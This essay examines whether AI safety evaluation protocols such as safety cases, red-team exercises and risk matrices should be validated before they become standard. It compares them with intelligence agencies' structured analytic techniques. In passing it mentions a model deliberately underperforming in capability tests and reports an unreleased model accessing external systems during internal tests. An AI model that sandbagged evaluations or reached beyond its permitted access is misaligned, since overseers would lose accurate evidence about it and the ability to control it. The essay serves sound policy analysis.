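# Should AI safety evaluation protocols be validated before they become standard practice?

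## What the protocols are and what validating them would mean

An AI safety evaluation protocol is a set procedure for producing or reviewing evidence about an AI system's safety. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier" models) run these procedures before a model's release, as do government institutes and outside evaluators. Laws now call for some of this work. Validating a protocol means testing whether it does what people adopt it to do. The dispute is over whether someone should show that a protocol makes its users' judgments more accurate before it becomes standard practice, or whether that can wait. The protocols that come up most often are the safety case, the red-team exercise and the risk matrix.

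### Three protocols

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The format emerged in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model could not do harm on that scale even if it tried, because its abilities stop short of certain red lines. The evidence includes a record of the expert consultation that set the red lines, the results of capability tests, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast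 of how far the model could improve after release.

The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. The board or regulator presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step of the argument. In the sketch, an obvious defeater would be that the model deliberately underperformed in the tests.

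In a red-team exercise, people or programs attack or challenge a system, or a conclusion about it, to find its faults. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two ways the institute, a government body, has its experts test a model. They may take a scenario, such as a particular crime, and check whether the model helps with each step. Or they may start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explore how far the model can get. Full exercises can take several weeks. They cover less than automated tests, and testers usually try each scenario only once, so a single exercise gives little idea of how much the result would change with a different team or at a different time.

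A risk matrix is a grid that ranks risks by bands of likelihood and severity. Suppose a developer judges that its model is unlikely to help someone carry out a biological attack, but that the impact of such an attack would be high. The matrix might rank this combination "moderate", and company policy might permit the release of a model with moderate risks if staff monitor its use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives a similar pairing as an example, along with a numerical version that uses percentage ranges for likelihood and euro ranges for damage. Both versions reduce each estimate to a band, so two quite different risks can end up in the same cell.

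In practice, the protocols are used together. A red-team report can serve as evidence in a safety case, and a matrix can express the level of risk that the case is used to defend.

### Measuring the system and improving the judgment

People who ask whether a protocol works often conflate two questions. The first is whether a test measures the property of the AI system that it is meant to measure. The second is whether the whole procedure, including the write-up and the review, makes decision-makers' judgments more accurate than they would be without it.

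More has been written about the measurement question. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, approach it using the vocabulary of psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. Their running example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might infer from this that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The first claim concerns a criterion, which an evaluator can observe directly, while the second concerns a construct, an abstract property that an evaluator can only infer from indicators. The paper treats validity as a property of the claim someone bases on a score, and holds that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what the test recorded. The same benchmark may therefore support a modest claim but not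 an ambitious one.

Safety claims tend to leave out information needed to judge risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, looks about equally safe on two kinds of test request, refusing 97.8% of those concerning self-harm and 95.1% of those concerning hate or toxicity. But real users make the second kind of request nearly three times as often. Multiplying the non-refusal rate by how common the requests are gives an estimated exposure about six times higher for hate than for self-harm. This estimate still doesn't account for how much damage an answer does.

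Better tests would not settle the judgment question. Two review boards could receive the same test results for the same ten models, one as bare results and the other built into safety cases. If the board with the safety cases more often approves a model with a serious fault because the argument reads well, the protocol has done harm, even though every test in it measured what it was meant to measure. Conversely, a rough test may help people who know how far to discount it. Telling these situations apart requires evidence about outcomes, such as accuracy or harm avoided, rather than evidence that staff followed the procedure or liked it. Of the two questions, the judgment question matters more to the dispute over adoption and has been studied much less.

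### Kinds of validity

Three terms from psychometrics apply to protocols as well as to tests. One is face validity, which means that a method looks on inspection as if it should work. This is weak evidence, and Salaudeen and colleagues mention it only in a footnote, but it probably has a strong influence on decisions to adopt a method. For example, Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work and that practitioners mostly consider them effective anyway.

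Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. A red-team exercise is supposed to measure how well a model's safeguards resist attack. If a more skilful team would have broken the same safeguards in an afternoon, the result partly measures the team's skill.

Criterion validity is how well a test's results agree with or predict an independent measure of the same thing. Salaudeen and colleagues divide it into concurrent validity, which is agreement with another validated assessment under the same conditions, and predictive validity, which is how well the test predicts later outcomes. For red teaming, checking predictive validity would mean comparing what the team found with what attackers manage to do after release.

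An adequate criterion for validating these protocols is hard to find. The AI Security Institute intends its quick automated tests to correlate with red teaming and with human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. It treats how far the automated tests can replace these methods as an open question. Red teaming is thus used to check other tests, although its own agreement with real-world events has not yet been shown. The institute thought the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

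Salaudeen and colleagues also list consequential validity, which concerns the real-world effects of interpreting and using a test. This comes closest to the judgment question but is broader, because it includes effects such as a benchmark's influence on what researchers choose to study.

### Scoring a judgment

Judgment accuracy is how close people's stated probabilities or verdicts come to the truth. For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability that a person gave to an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a reviewer who gives a probability of 0.9 that a safeguard will survive a month of outside attack:

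- The safeguard survives: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- The safeguard fails: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, while a confident wrong answer scores much worse. A single score means little, so testers average scores over many judgments.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a reviewer gives each of 100 safeguards a 0.9 probability of surviving and 90 survive, the reviewer is well calibrated, and the average score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A colleague who could tell in advance which ten would fail would score 0. Calibration is therefore only part of accuracy, and anyone who knows the overall survival rate can achieve it by giving that rate for every safeguard.

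Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, unlike bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Suppose three reviewers read the same safety case and estimate the probability that the safeguard will survive at 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, and it does survive. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, average 0.151. If all three had given their mean estimate of 0.683, each would have scored 0.100. The difference, 0.051, equals the variance of the three estimates. A protocol could therefore improve accuracy just by bringing reviewers' estimates closer together, provided it did not move them towards a wrong answer. Agreement alone does not show that accuracy has improved, since a protocol that made every reviewer equally overconfident would also remove the noise.

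The score barely separates estimates of very rare events, which is a serious limit for catastrophic risk. Suppose one reviewer puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in ten million, another puts it at one in ten thousand, and no disaster happens. Their scores differ by about a hundred-millionth, too little for any feasible study to use, although one estimate is a thousand times the other. Anyone who wants to score reviewers therefore has to pick questions whose answers arrive soon, like the month of attacks, or questions whose answers the testers already know. For example, testers can plant a fault in a safety case, called a seeded flaw, and count how many reviewers catch it.

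### How far the protocols are already standard

Companies began publishing safety frameworks before the law addressed them. A safety framework is a developer's standing plan for assessing and reducing the risks of all its frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns a single system. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, sixteen companies had committed to publishing a framework and four had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. The typical framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and calls for extra safeguards once a model crosses one. A safety case would also require the developer to explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough. The findings in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, describe published frameworks as an industry best practice among the major developers.

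The EU's code comes closest to naming methods. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by adhering to it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that have signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that, to enforce the Act, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

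The code does not make any of the three protocols compulsory. Its safety chapter requires model evaluations and lists red teaming as one of several example methods. It also requires an estimate of each systemic risk, which can be expressed in formats such as a matrix, scores or a probability distribution. Before release, the developer must also give the AI Office a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, though the chapter does not prescribe how to structure the argument.

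The chapter is fairly demanding about measurement. Evaluations must have internal validity (sound results within the test setting) and external validity (results that can stand in for the model's behaviour outside it), and they must be reproducible. The chapter mentions the accuracy of judgments only in passing. Developers must leave a safety margin for the uncertainties in their risk assessments, and one of the examples given is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". That is a record of how accurate past judgments were, but the chapter does not require anyone to compile one. Its glossary defines best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as best for assessing and mitigating the risks, so a method can qualify on face validity alone.

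The American state laws prescribe less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten matters on which they must describe their approach, including capability thresholds, mitigations and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act lists almost the same ten and requires a description "in detail". The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither list mentions safety cases, red teams or matrices, so developers choose their own protocols. In New York, a developer that then breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to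 $3 million for later ones.

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes beyond the California and New York laws by requiring independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the duties to publish a framework and to undergo an annual audit both begin on 1 January 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars financial ties between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls. These audits provide evidence about procedure, so an auditor could truthfully pass a developer that had followed its framework exactly but misjudged the risk of every model it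 released.

At the end of 2026, the duty to evaluate and disclose is well on the way to being standard, but companies still largely choose their own methods. Martino Lena objects that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. Those who want validation first still have an opportunity, since lawmakers have not yet required a particular protocol.

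The main precedent in this debate comes from intelligence work. After 2001, intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques (SATs) as standard practice with almost no evidence that the techniques improved judgment. SATs are step-by-step methods that analysts use to lay out their reasoning and counter bias.

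## The case for validating first

People who want AI safety protocols validated before adoption worry that testing is less likely afterwards. Once an organisation has trained its staff in a method and built its rules around it, a bad result would be embarrassing and expensive, so the test tends not to happen. This worry doesn't depend on believing that the protocols fail. Its proponents can cite the example of the intelligence agencies, which had plausible methods, a strong motive to improve and about a decade to find out whether the methods worked.

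### How SATs became standard practice

The techniques are older than the attacks of September 2001. In 1998 American intelligence failed to foresee a nuclear test by India. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Admiral David Jeremiah, who assessed the failure, endorsed red-team analysis, and George Tenet, then the director of central intelligence, called for a permanent system of exposing analysis to contrary views. A year later Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, published *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which applied research on cognitive bias to analysts' work. In his best-known technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the analyst lists the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, rates how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Using such techniques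 was still optional at this stage.

The intelligence failure over Iraq gave them a much larger role. Before the 2003 invasion, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and could have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. In July 2004 Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate committee that investigated these judgments, blamed "collective group think". He said it had led the agencies to treat ambiguous evidence, such as purchases of equipment with both civilian and military uses, as conclusive (PBS, 2004). John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, responded that the agency was adding "devil's advocate" reviews to all future national intelligence estimates (Toledo Blade, 2004).

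That December the U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Sections 1017 and 1019 set general requirements for analysis without naming SATs, though secondary sources, including Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, often report that the act mandated them. Section 1017 gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to set up a process for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", commonly called red-team analysis, "as appropriate". Section 1019 required the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and free of political considerations, and that it meets "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft".

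The act also required the director to report to the intelligence committees within 270 days on the implementation of the alternative-analysis process, but not on its effect. Section 1019 requires regular reviews of finished papers. Its criteria include whether a paper describes the quality of its sources, expresses uncertainty properly, separates evidence from assumptions and includes alternatives where appropriate, but not whether the paper turned out to be right.

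Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned the act's general language into standards for analysts. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), replaced the first version, which dates from 2007. Under the 2015 version, analysts "must employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". Like the act, it does not mention SATs, but it makes accuracy one of nine tradecraft standards and requires every agency to evaluate its papers against the standards. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the government's *IC Analytic Standards* page.

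The act required challenge and good tradecraft, and agency managers decided to provide them through structured analytic techniques (SATs). *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, describes how far this had gone. The Defense Intelligence Agency was training every new analyst in four techniques, and Marine Corps Intelligence had worked with RAND to develop 28 structured models, approaches and techniques. Some analysts in RAND's focus group chose to use SATs and others had to, so it is fair to say that some offices mandated them, although the act did not.

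### What the agencies found out about the effect

Heuer himself pointed out in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or the resources to test SATs systematically. Two years later, a National Academies committee of scientists credited him with remarkable success in getting the techniques accepted, but noted in *Conclusions and Recommendations* that the community had never gone on to evaluate them. The committee saw theoretical reasons to expect SATs to improve analysis, and others to expect them to hinder it. It thought that without tests, one could only speculate about which effect would be stronger in which conditions.

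The committee recommended that the community adopt "scientifically validated analytical methods" and evaluate the performance of all its methods. Each analysis would include its method and numerical probabilities, and researchers could search a database of the results for factors associated with accuracy. The committee also proposed an "Analytical Olympics", in which analysts and methods would compete to give the best-calibrated probabilities. It recognised that agencies might decline because critics can use the evidence an organisation gathers in order to learn.

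The same National Research Council committee reports in *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) that right-heart catheterization, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to monitor very ill patients, was already standard practice when researchers rigorously evaluated it and found that it increased deaths. The council cites only one study, from 1996, which is thin support for a claim about mortality. Still, the example shows how a procedure can spread through a scientifically trained profession before anyone checks it.

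RAND's 2014 interviews suggest that the committee's advice had little effect. RAND spoke to managers, analysts and methodologists, and none of their agencies routinely measured how often staff used SATs or how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The agencies and ODNI did evaluate samples of finished papers, but without examining what SATs contributed or trying to assess accuracy, even though accuracy was one of the standards. Artner and colleagues explain that a reviewer can judge accuracy only if the right answer is known by the time of the review, and that a crude score would reward analysts who made easy calls and punish those who attempted hard ones.

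There was already reason to doubt at least one of the remedies from 2004, the use of a devil's advocate. Artner and colleagues cite academic work, including a 2001 paper, that found a devil's advocate does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes leaves them more confident in their original view.

RAND also ran a pilot review of 63 papers, to show how a larger study might work.

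| Papers in the pilot | Number | Number showing use of a SAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments from two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers from July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| Random sample of DIA and CIA papers from 2013, on four issues | 20 | 8 |

The 18 papers that used SATs generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications. The other papers tended to assume that current trends would continue, although the reviewers thought many of them incisive. This is the most favourable evidence in the RAND report, but it is weak. The reviewers did not examine accuracy, and they warned against applying their conclusions to intelligence papers in general. The most common technique in the sample was the alternative scenario, which describes several ways that events might turn out. A paper that uses this technique will almost inevitably cover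 more outcomes than one that doesn't, so the finding shows little more than that the authors followed the procedure.

Official enthusiasm did not guarantee use either. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and one in three reported never using the techniques. Use was associated with training in analysis (Cramér's V = 0.41, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one) and, more weakly, with believing the techniques were valuable (0.23). It was not significantly associated with time pressure, although analysts in RAND's interviews often complained that SATs took too long. A survey of one agency cannot show what happened across the whole community. But if the pattern was at all common, agencies had users and non-users working side by side for years and could have compared their accuracy. The comparison would have needed care, because analysts who used the techniques may have differed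 in other ways from those who did not.

Coulthart's review of existing research found moderate to strong evidence for three of the twelve structured analytic techniques he examined, including analysis of competing hypotheses, and he does not oppose the techniques in general. Supporters of validating first can accept this finding, because the techniques were adopted before his review and so could not have been adopted because of it.

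### The argument from this history

Psychologists who study judgment have used this record to make a more general argument about how people choose methods. Someone thinks of a technique, finds that it seems good and acts as though it were good. Critics of SATs call this the "goodness heuristic" and object that most ideas that seem good fail when tested. Heuer relied on something like it when he defended ACH on grounds of common sense. His reasoning was plausible, because if analysts tend to fix on one explanation, making them list several ought to help. But plausibility does not separate techniques that work from the many plausible ones that turned out to do nothing.

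Agencies then adopt techniques by imitation when they should rely on evidence. When the most powerful intelligence community in the world endorses a technique, allied services adopt it to keep up with what everyone now calls best practice, and because working together is easier when everyone uses the same methods. If a dozen agencies use ACH but eleven of them copied the first, those eleven add almost no evidence that it works, though an outsider may suppose that all twelve found it useful.

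Critics also argue that the designers of SATs concentrated on bias and neglected noise. Many of the numbered steps leave the analyst to decide what the instruction means, so following them may not reduce noise as much as it seems it should. ACH, for example, requires a rating of how "consistent" each item of evidence is with each hypothesis. Suppose that nine in ten secret weapons plants buy a certain kind of pump, but only one in twenty buyers is a weapons plant, because many ordinary factories buy it too. One analyst might take consistency to mean the probability of the purchase given a weapons plant, which is 0.9, while another takes it to mean the probability of a weapons plant given the purchase, which is 0.05. The two may give opposite ratings even though they agree on every fact.

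Analysts need to know the direction of a bias to correct it sensibly. Analytic training warns against overconfidence, but some studies of strategic intelligence forecasts have found underconfidence. Suppose a group of underconfident analysts gives a probability of 0.7 to events that happen 90% of the time. Their average Brier score is 0.13. If a course on overconfidence persuades them to lower these estimates to 0.6, their score worsens to 0.18. If they had instead been giving 0.9 to events that happen 70% of the time, lowering their estimates to 0.8 would have improved their score from 0.25 to 0.22. Only a record of the analysts' past accuracy shows whether the course would help them.

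Finally, people may trust a structured method more than they should. An analyst who fills in a matrix still uses intuition to choose the hypotheses and rate each cell, but readers are less likely to notice it there. The analyst may become more confident in the conclusion even though it is no better, and managers who believe they have dealt with bias may stop looking for other remedies. This is why critics reject the common defence that an imperfect technique must be better than none.

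The lack of systematic testing is well documented. The claims about noise, misdirected correction and false confidence are hypotheses about what SATs might do, and were presented as such. The case for validation requires only that harm be about as plausible as benefit before the test, which is roughly the National Academies committee's view, and that tests be affordable. The critics' argument about cost is strong. If a bad intelligence judgment can cost a trillion dollars, then research that makes one such mistake less likely by one in 100,000 is worth $10 million.

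There is also some evidence that measurement can fit into ordinary work. The National Research Council describes a Canadian programme that gave intelligence analysts feedback on the quality of their judgments. David Mandel of Defence Research and Development Canada told the council's committee that simple training had improved performance significantly, with little disruption.

### Carrying the argument over to AI

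In AI, calls for validation have mostly concerned tests of models. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, made an early case for it in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024). Developers had begun to base safety decisions on model evaluations, and Apollo expected that laws might do the same. A result that blocked a release could cost a company a great deal, and the company might challenge it in court. Apollo thought existing evaluations would not withstand that scrutiny.

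Apollo cited a study which found that small changes in a prompt's formatting could shift the accuracy of some openly available models by up to 76 percentage points. It was also worried about negative results. A model may fail a test of its maximum capability, only for someone to find a better way of prompting it a month later. The models in those studies are long out of date, but the concern still applies to any safety case that rests on a model's inability to do harm, because a better prompt could show that the model is capable of it.

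Apollo Research took its model of progress from aviation. In the early twentieth century, pioneers were mainly trying to get aircraft to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, the industry and governments agreed on basic standards, and after about 1960 statistical analysis began to support them. Apollo considers a field "ready for law" only at the last of these stages, when it has widely accepted techniques and clear consequences for each result. Researchers should by then also be able to state how accurately evaluations of current systems predict the behaviour of future ones.

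Salaudeen et al. (2025) and Yu et al. (2026) made parts of the same demand. Like Apollo, they focus mainly on measurement, whereas the SAT history is relevant to the judgment of the people who use a procedure.

Apollo does not mention intelligence analysis, so applying the lesson of SATs to AI protocols is an inference from two separate histories. Several features match, however. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners have faith in safety cases, which looks like the goodness heuristic. The EU code defines best practice by what model providers accept, which leaves plenty of room for providers to imitate one another. The AI Security Institute's red-teamers usually try each scenario once, so they cannot tell how noisy their findings are. A safety case presumes that the system is unsafe. That presumption is a sensible correction if reviewers tend to approve too much, but it would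 add to the error if they were already too strict.

California and New York leave the choice of protocol to developers, much as Congress left the choice of technique to the intelligence agencies in its 2004 intelligence reform act. Within a decade, structured analytic techniques (SATs) were part of analysts' basic training, although neither of the act's main sections on analysis named them. Anyone who waits for a law to prescribe safety cases before asking for evidence that they work may therefore wait too long, particularly if standards are hard to withdraw once in place.

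The analogy is less convincing for red teaming of AI models. A SAT mostly rearranges information the analyst already has, as does a risk matrix or the argument in a safety case, whereas a red team that attacks a model produces new information. If the team gets past the safeguards, it has found a real fault, whether or not the exercise makes anyone better calibrated. Relying on an unvalidated exercise is most dangerous when the team finds nothing and a review board has to decide how reassuring that is.

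## The case for adopting now and testing in use

Most people who want to adopt protocols early accept that testing would be useful, but think the protocols are worth using before the results are in. Richards Heuer went further, arguing that common sense could settle whether his technique, ACH, worked. He made this argument by email in August 2010, after members of an online forum for intelligence educators suggested testing ACH by experiment. He thought it obvious that looking for evidence inconsistent with each hypothesis generally improves analysis, and that starting from several hypotheses is better than weighing the pros and cons of one. He doubted that anyone could run a good experiment on either point. If a test did not replicate exactly how analysts use ACH, he "would be inclined to ignore it and stick with my common sense judgment".

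This is partly reasonable, because a student who spends 40 minutes on an invented puzzle has no colleagues, no deadline and no years of reading about the country in question, so a disappointing result might reveal little about a team at the CIA. But no experiment replicates working conditions exactly, so Heuer's condition would allow defenders of ACH to dismiss any bad result. Common sense also supports only parts of the technique. An analyst can list several hypotheses without filling in a matrix, and rating a hundred cells might use up time better spent on the two items of evidence that matter.

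Many intelligence practitioners defend SATs more modestly. They doubt that the techniques can replace expertise and intuition, but hope to gain insight from them, as when an exercise makes a team notice an assumption or a possibility it had missed. The broader range of outcomes in RAND's pilot weakly supports this view. A test of accuracy might miss this benefit, since a team that draws attention to an unlikely disaster may help a government prepare for it even if it never happens.

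Still, researchers could measure insight by giving teams old cases in which the true explanation was surprising and counting how many teams think of it with and without the technique. And if SATs work mainly when experts use them, that is a reason to hesitate before making them part of every new analyst's training.

### The proposals for AI safety cases

Early proposals for AI safety cases came with many warnings. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might build a safety case. The developer defines the system and its setting, lists unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions, for example that nobody can steal the model. It then breaks the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part and from their interactions. The aim is to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the period of use is below a threshold such as 0.1%.

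They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: it could not do so given the restrictions in place.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges that it is safe.

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

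Later that year, Buhl and colleagues advised developers to start writing safety cases for their next generation of models, and to commit to not deploying future generations until a case had passed internal review. But they told decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust, because the conclusions might be unreliable and biased, and people might trust them too much. They also thought regulators might want to wait until they could explain what they expected. Their advice therefore supports practising now, but offers only qualified support for adopting a standard.

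The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar argument. In August 2024 it said that full safety cases could not yet be written for models much more advanced than those of the day, but that it was "crucial to start now" with sketches. AISI published several blog posts on safety cases up to May 2025, but no post title or summary from then until late October 2026 mentions them. The institute may simply have changed its vocabulary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published that October, proposes working with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements.

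OpenAI has moved closer to making safety cases routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star".

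### Decisions that will not wait

The most pressing argument for adoption is that people are already deciding whether AI systems are safe enough. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that some releases had recently crossed new capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the developers' own frameworks. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests. Someone then had to decide when the run could resume, and no validated protocol existed for that decision. On this view, refusing to use an untested protocol means relying on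 judgment that is also untested and less structured.

Developers and politicians have both stressed the urgency of acting. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends establishing agreed safeguards, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, including the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of independent verification of developers' claims. The committee also points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation for access to new models.

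This shows that decision-makers need some way to decide, but not that a structured way is better than what they would otherwise do, which is the point in dispute. Experienced staff might make better decisions by arguing freely over the test results than by reading a polished argument that the system is safe. A board can also use a protocol without treating it as standard. It could read a safety case this month, say openly that the method is experimental, and drop it next year.

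The cautious version of the position also has a difficulty. A board that must rule on a training run next week has to rely on something. Buhl and colleagues advise against relying on the safety case in front of it, but that gives the board little help in deciding how much weight the case deserves. Evidence of how often reviewers of such cases are wrong would help.

### Purposes other than accuracy

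Supporters also point out that a protocol may be worth having even if it doesn't make anyone's judgment more accurate. Buhl and colleagues list several uses for a safety case. Writing the argument down exposes implicit assumptions, shows which conclusions are in doubt when a safeguard stops working, and helps people who disagree find the step they disagree on. A case can also give governments and customers a reason to trust a system, and let a regulator learn what developers are doing before it has any power to penalise them. In 2025, AISI's alignment team, which works on AI systems that might pursue their own goals outside human control, planned to sketch safety cases to find gaps in current approaches and turn them into research problems.

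OpenAI's guidelines emphasize accountability. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a team member who did not write the safety case must write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check the case's claims. OpenAI also keeps tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do so that investigators can trace what went wrong.

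Clymer and colleagues proposed similar checks from outside the company. Independent experts would write a "risk case" against the system, so that a regulator hears both sides, much as a court does. Auditors would keep monitoring the system after release, and the regulator would revoke approval if new evidence undermined the case that the system is safe. Where possible, regulators would turn their guidelines into hard standards, which are more objective and make it easier to hold people to account.

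These are good reasons to keep records and assign responsibility, but they don't justify citing a protocol as evidence that a system is safe. A developer may fairly say that its safety case shows who approved the model and why. If it also says that the model is safe because it passed a safety case review, it needs evidence that such reviews are accurate. The AI Security Institute kept to this distinction in 2024, when it valued independent evaluations for encouraging developers to make their best efforts, not as certificates of safety. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) has a narrower purpose, which is to explain how the company's practices align with emerging legal requirements in California and the EU. It can do that well even if the company's risk estimates are wrong.

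Safety cases are also harder to separate from accuracy than this defence suggests. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case is distinctive because it makes a claim about outcomes, that the system is safe enough, rather than a claim that staff followed good practice. Without that claim, it is closer to an audit file. OpenAI's vetoes likewise do little good unless the people who hold them can tell a sound case from a faulty one. The dissent report may help, though it could backfire, as devil's advocates sometimes have.

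The other purposes, such as transparency, also need checking. Buhl and colleagues observe that safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders may find them harder to scrutinise than a short set of public rules. A researcher could test fairly easily whether a safety case helps an auditor find the cause of an accident, or helps two experts locate their disagreement.

### Learning from use

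A third argument is that nobody can test a protocol properly until people have used it. An experiment on safety cases needs realistic safety cases and reviewers who know how to read them, and in 2024 there were hardly any of either. Buhl and colleagues thought writing cases was probably essential for improving the method, and that reviewing them would build the skills reviewers need. They suggested that provisional review bodies only give advice at first and get power over decisions later.

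Safety policies and evaluation guidance are accumulating. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), up from four in 2024. AISI (2026) reported in July that an international network of government institutes had completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation.

Using a protocol can also produce evidence of how accurate its estimates are. Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep a safety case up to date after release and compare its estimates with events. Suppose a case estimates that a safeguard will stop 99% of harmful requests. After release, the developer examines a sample of 10,000 such requests and finds that 300 got through. That is a failure rate of 3%, three times the expected 1%, so reviewers have reason to trust this kind of estimate less. OpenAI's dissent reports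 could serve a similar purpose. If the author and the dissenter both state probabilities for events that will soon be settled, the company will gradually learn whose estimates tend to be more accurate.

This is probably the best of the four arguments, but it depends on someone collecting the data. Otherwise, a protocol can easily stay in use without ever being tested. The intelligence agencies did not collect the data for SATs, and did not even fund a continuation of RAND's pilot, although its results were favourable.

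Even a diligent developer would learn little about some questions from ordinary use. Tracking a safeguard shows whether an estimate in the safety case was right, but not whether the case improved the board's judgment. That requires a comparison, which is harder to arrange once every board uses the same format. Serious errors may also be too rare to count. If twelve developers each wrote four safety cases a year, and one case in 20 missed a serious fault, two or three of the 48 cases would miss one each year, and some of those misses might never be discovered. A trial with deliberately planted flaws could produce more information in a week.

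OpenAI describes its guidelines as early and expects them to evolve, so a slow study might test a version that nobody uses any more. The expected changes are a reason to run quick tests of the parts likely to last, such as the dissent report, and to avoid writing this year's version into law.

### What other industries do

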